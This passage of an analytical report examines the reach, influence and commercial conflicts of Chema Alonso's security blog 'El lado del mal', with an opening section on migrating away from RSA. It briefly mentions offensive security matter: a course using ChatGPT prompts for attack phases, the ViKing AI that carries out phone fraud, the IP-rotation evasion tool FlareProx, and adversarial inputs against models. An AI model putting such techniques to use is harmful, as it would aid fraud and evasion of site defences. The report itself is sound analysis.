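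The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause, so the research might produce further findings, which is a reason to start the switch early. But nothing in the statement suggests that a company should replace RSA within days, and a rushed replacement can introduce new security holes.

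"As soon as possible" also means different things for different uses of RSA. Secrets that must last for years should come first, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to break the encryption. Website signatures are less urgent, since nobody can use a future method to impersonate a bank today. Replacing RSA isn't enough by itself, because many connections use elliptic curves to set up their keys, and a large quantum computer could break those too.

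Engineers can also guard against the possibility that the replacements prove weak. For key agreement, browsers and web services already combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. Since the review group expects the lattice attack to improve, it would be sensible to build systems whose cryptographic method is easy to change again.

Most of this is work for companies and software makers. As Diario Junio told its readers, ordinary internet users can do little except install the updates when they arrive.

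## Who reads the blog, and what influence can be shown

It isn't clear how many people read *El lado del mal*, because no dated figures for its visitors, subscribers or followers were available. The best guide to its reach is the range of channels Alonso uses. A post has influence if somebody uses an idea or technique from it, and a popular blog may have little influence of this kind.

### Channels and audience

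In December 2026 Alonso's sidebar linked to 14 feeds and social accounts. A Telegram channel and an RSS feed belong to the blog itself. Most of the others are in Alonso's name, including accounts on TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and Whakoom, a site for comics collectors. Follower counts for these accounts would be a poor measure of the blog's readership, because many followers may only want the talks or the comics.

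Readers can also join a public chat on MyPublicInbox, a platform for contacting well-known people. In July 2025, the sidebar beside Alonso's *LightShed versus NightShade & Glaze* (2025) began with an offer of a video meeting with him through the same platform. By December 2026, the chat was at the top and the video meeting had become a link further down.

The blog's sidebar lists DragonJAR in Colombia and 8.8 in Chile as distributors of 0xWord's books, and both have web pages for them. This shows that the publisher is looking for readers outside Spain, but not how many copies it sells there.

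Alonso also reaches people who may never open the blog. In February 2025 he gave an interview of about 15 minutes to a podcast from Spain's public broadcaster RTVE on the "deep web", the part of the internet that search engines don't index. That spring he discussed AI's effects on work, business, education and society for almost two hours on Jon Hernández's AI podcast. In July he gave an hour-long interview on cybersecurity and AI to Cylum Cybersecurity Talks.

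Alonso puts such recordings on YouTube and announces them on El lado del mal. The Cylum announcement of 19 July was that day's "post diario" ("daily post"), though it consisted of a video and a few lines about summer, comics and swimming pools. He was still posting daily, a habit from 2010, but the number of posts is a poor guide to how much technical material he publishes.

Alonso also reaches people through conferences, and often speaks at international security events, including Black Hat and DEF CON. His biography at Nerdearla, a free technology conference, gives his Cloudflare title and his previous jobs at Telefónica and Informática 64 but doesn't mention the blog. Organisers may well invite him because he is a prominent executive and a good speaker, so an invitation is weak evidence that his posts matter to them.

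### Traces in other people's work

No known thesis, reading list or official guide takes an idea about language model security from the blog or its two AI books. Journalists do repeat Alonso's opinions. For example, in an article about Cloudflare's importance, Venegas reported his claim that AI can exploit vulnerabilities with a single prompt. But that is evidence of interest in Alonso rather than in his blog.

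A teaching project at the University of Cádiz provides the kind of evidence of influence that is missing for Alonso, but for another author. In *Análisis y desarrollo de prompts de inteligencia artificial para aprender a atacar*, Boubeta Puig describes how he and his colleagues used ChatGPT to teach hacking and security auditing in the academic year 2024–25. They first reviewed existing prompts in books, journals and electronic resources, and singled out a 2023 book by A. Muñoz whose title refers to more than 100 prompt injections for ChatGPT.

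The teachers then wrote their own prompts for four phases of an authorised attack: collecting public information, scanning the target, breaking in, and gaining higher privileges. Students used one prompt to learn how to examine a network with nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on it, and another to work through a risk analysis using MAGERIT, the Spanish public administration's method. They handed in the reports that ChatGPT produced. The teachers had planned to award badges automatically but marked the reports by hand because the prompts were too complex.

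The project covered an undergraduate course with 90 students and a master's course with 22. Among those who replied to a survey afterwards, 73% of the undergraduates and all the master's students agreed that the new elements had helped them understand the material. The published percentages are consistent with about 15 undergraduate replies and 4 master's replies, so most students probably didn't answer. A satisfaction survey also can't show that the prompts taught students more than ordinary exercises would have.

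Even so, Boubeta Puig clearly links a Spanish book on prompts to a university course. *Hacking IA* wasn't among the books at the top of Alonso's sidebar in July 2025 and may not have been out when the teachers did their review, so their choice of Muñoz doesn't mean they rejected it. *Hacking & Pentesting con Inteligencia Artificial*, whose subject is closer to the project's, was there by July, but it too may have come out after the review.

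Latin American students who write about language model security seem to rely mainly on research in English. One Colombian thesis, about stopping chatbots from revealing personal data, has 41 references, none of them by Alonso. It does cite journalism, including two articles from the newspaper *El País* and one from an English-language security news site.

A blog can be useful without being cited often. A security tester who tries one of Alonso's demonstrations at work has no reason to publish anything about it. Alonso also reports other people's research, and a student who first heard of LightShed from him would normally cite Foerster and colleagues, who developed it. The lack of citations is therefore better evidence about the blog's standing in universities than about its use by practitioners, on which there is hardly any evidence either way.

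### What other Spanish-language sources offer

Spanish-speaking readers have many alternatives to Alonso's blog. The blog elhacker.NET and the technology site Xataka also cover attacks on chatbots, and Hackplayers, another hacking blog, covers subjects similar to those in Alonso's technical posts. In 2025 Hackplayers published posts on SetupHijack, a tool that exploits carelessly written Windows installers to gain full control of a computer, and ViKing, an AI system that can carry out telephone fraud by itself. It has also explained MITRE ATLAS, a framework that catalogues threats to AI systems.

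Microsiervos' *Archivo por categorías* includes a security section for a more general public. In June 2026 its writers warned readers about convincing fake messages that appeared to come from Booking, and discussed a US plan to make buyers of prepaid phone cards identify themselves. Alvy, one of the site's writers, doubted that AI could break RSA-2048. Alonso's employer had backed the official warning, so readers benefited from having both blogs on that question.

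Universities and conferences offer more formal material. *Protegiendo Aplicaciones de IA* (Zambrano Hernández, Peña Hidalgo and colleagues, 2025) is a bulletin on identifying and reducing the risks of language models, written for the security incident team at UNAD, a Colombian university. One of the four authors heads the university's master's programme in cybersecurity, so the bulletin could easily reach students.

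A technical report from Comillas, a university in Madrid, covers protecting AI in industry. It describes small changes to input data that lead a model to a wrong decision, much as Glaze's alterations mislead an image generator. In a factory, such a decision could halt production. The report recommends training models on examples of these attacks and monitoring for unusual data.

Someone who wants a structured course can take Universidad de Deusto's *Inteligencia Artificial para Expertos en Ciberseguridad*, a 45-hour programme that professionals can fit around their jobs. It covers generative AI and older kinds of machine learning.

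Alonso was not alone in discussing the subject early. *Inteligencia Artificial Ofensiva* (Hernández and Escribano, 2023), a talk at the Spanish security conference RootedCON, covered attacks that use AI. Its slides link to earlier talks on AI and security, the first from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A Spanish practitioner who knows about these attacks could have learned of them from many people.

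Alonso's advantages are his long archive, his contacts and his habit of collecting material. Few personal bloggers could get an interview with the president of Signal. One post on the blog lists more than 300 references to papers, posts and talks on hacking and security with AI. It is probably the most useful page for a practitioner who already knows the basics and wants to explore a particular attack.

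A beginner would probably do better with the UNAD bulletin or a course. Alonso writes about whatever interests him that day, so the posts don't build on one another, and a reader has to sort technical posts from announcements. The institutional sources appear less often, which is a drawback in a field that changes every month.

### Commercial interests and disclosure

Alonso has several business interests that overlap with what he writes about. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists him as the owner of 0xWord and a "consejero" (board member or adviser) of MyPublicInbox. The directory isn't fully reliable, because it also lists some Telefónica jobs he has left as current. But the blog carries advertisements for 0xWord's books and an invitation to publish with it, as one would expect if he owned the company.

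The same profile lists Alonso as a consejero of the Spanish news agency Europa Press from July 2025, so the agency's coverage of him would be weak evidence of his influence.

Alonso spent more than a decade at Telefónica and for years wrote the blog while he was an executive there. The company sold security services through ElevenPaths, the unit he had led. He now works for Cloudflare, which sells protection for applications built on language models. His posts about prompt injection can therefore help create demand for Cloudflare's products, even if they don't name them.

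Alonso is inconsistent about disclosing his involvement in what he writes about. On 5 September 2025 he published a post about a new MyPublicInbox feature that lets well-known people receive interview requests through a form. They can specify the topics they will discuss, say whether they expect payment and ask the platform to promote them. Alonso used his own profile as the example and wrote "estamos incluyendo nuevos módulos" ("we are adding new modules"). An attentive reader can infer from the "we" that he is involved, but the post doesn't explain how, or whether he stands to gain.

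Five days later he announced his interview with Meredith Whittaker and invited readers to contact her through her MyPublicInbox account. He again didn't mention his role. The advertisements for 0xWord's books at the top of the sidebar show only titles and covers, not who owns the publisher.

In the Whittaker interview, Alonso also asked about publishers losing traffic to language models, a subject that touches on Cloudflare's business. Cloudflare already helped publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and in July 2025 it introduced a way for publishers to charge those companies for access. Alonso was working at Cloudflare by the time of the interview, but *Entrevista con Meredith Whittaker, Presidente de Signal* (2025) does not mention this.

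All of this was public. Alonso's job at Cloudflare had been in the news, and his regular readers probably knew about it. But someone who found the interview through a search engine might not have, and one sentence would have told them. The omission matters more in the MyPublicInbox post, which is mostly promotion.

### Does his experience help or steer him?

Alonso's experience improves some of his writing. In 2010 he could show readers how to get round a gap in FOCA because he had worked on the program and knew how it handled links. When he interviewed Whittaker, he recognised that $50 million a year, which might seem high to someone without his background, was very little for running a service like Signal, because he had managed technology budgets for large companies.

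His work also puts him in contact with the companies and researchers he writes about. A security executive hears about attacks on customers, which an academic may not see until much later. This should help Alonso judge which published attacks are practical, although he may not be free to tell readers everything he knows.

Alonso's coverage of MyPublicInbox most strongly suggests that business influences his choice of subjects. Its form for requesting interviews has little to do with hacking, and he probably wouldn't have devoted a post to it if he had no connection with the platform.

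The evidence that Cloudflare influenced the blog is weaker. Alonso wrote about the dispute between artists and AI companies in July 2025, the month before he joined, so he was already interested in who profits from online content. Before he took the job, the blog's sidebar was also advertising *Quantum Security*, the 0xWord book that covers post-quantum cryptography. His later advice to abandon RSA could reflect that earlier interest as easily as Cloudflare's position. The advice also helps sell the book, so the earlier interest may itself have been partly commercial.

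Bias can also show in what a writer leaves out, which is harder to detect. FlareProx, a tool that Hackplayers covered in 2025, sends web requests through Cloudflare so that they appear to come from changing addresses. An attacker could use it to get around a website that blocks suspicious addresses. Alonso has always enjoyed explaining such tricks, but explaining this one would now mean showing readers how to abuse his employer's service. Comparing his coverage of such tools before and after August 2025 would test his independence better than looking for praise of Cloudflare.
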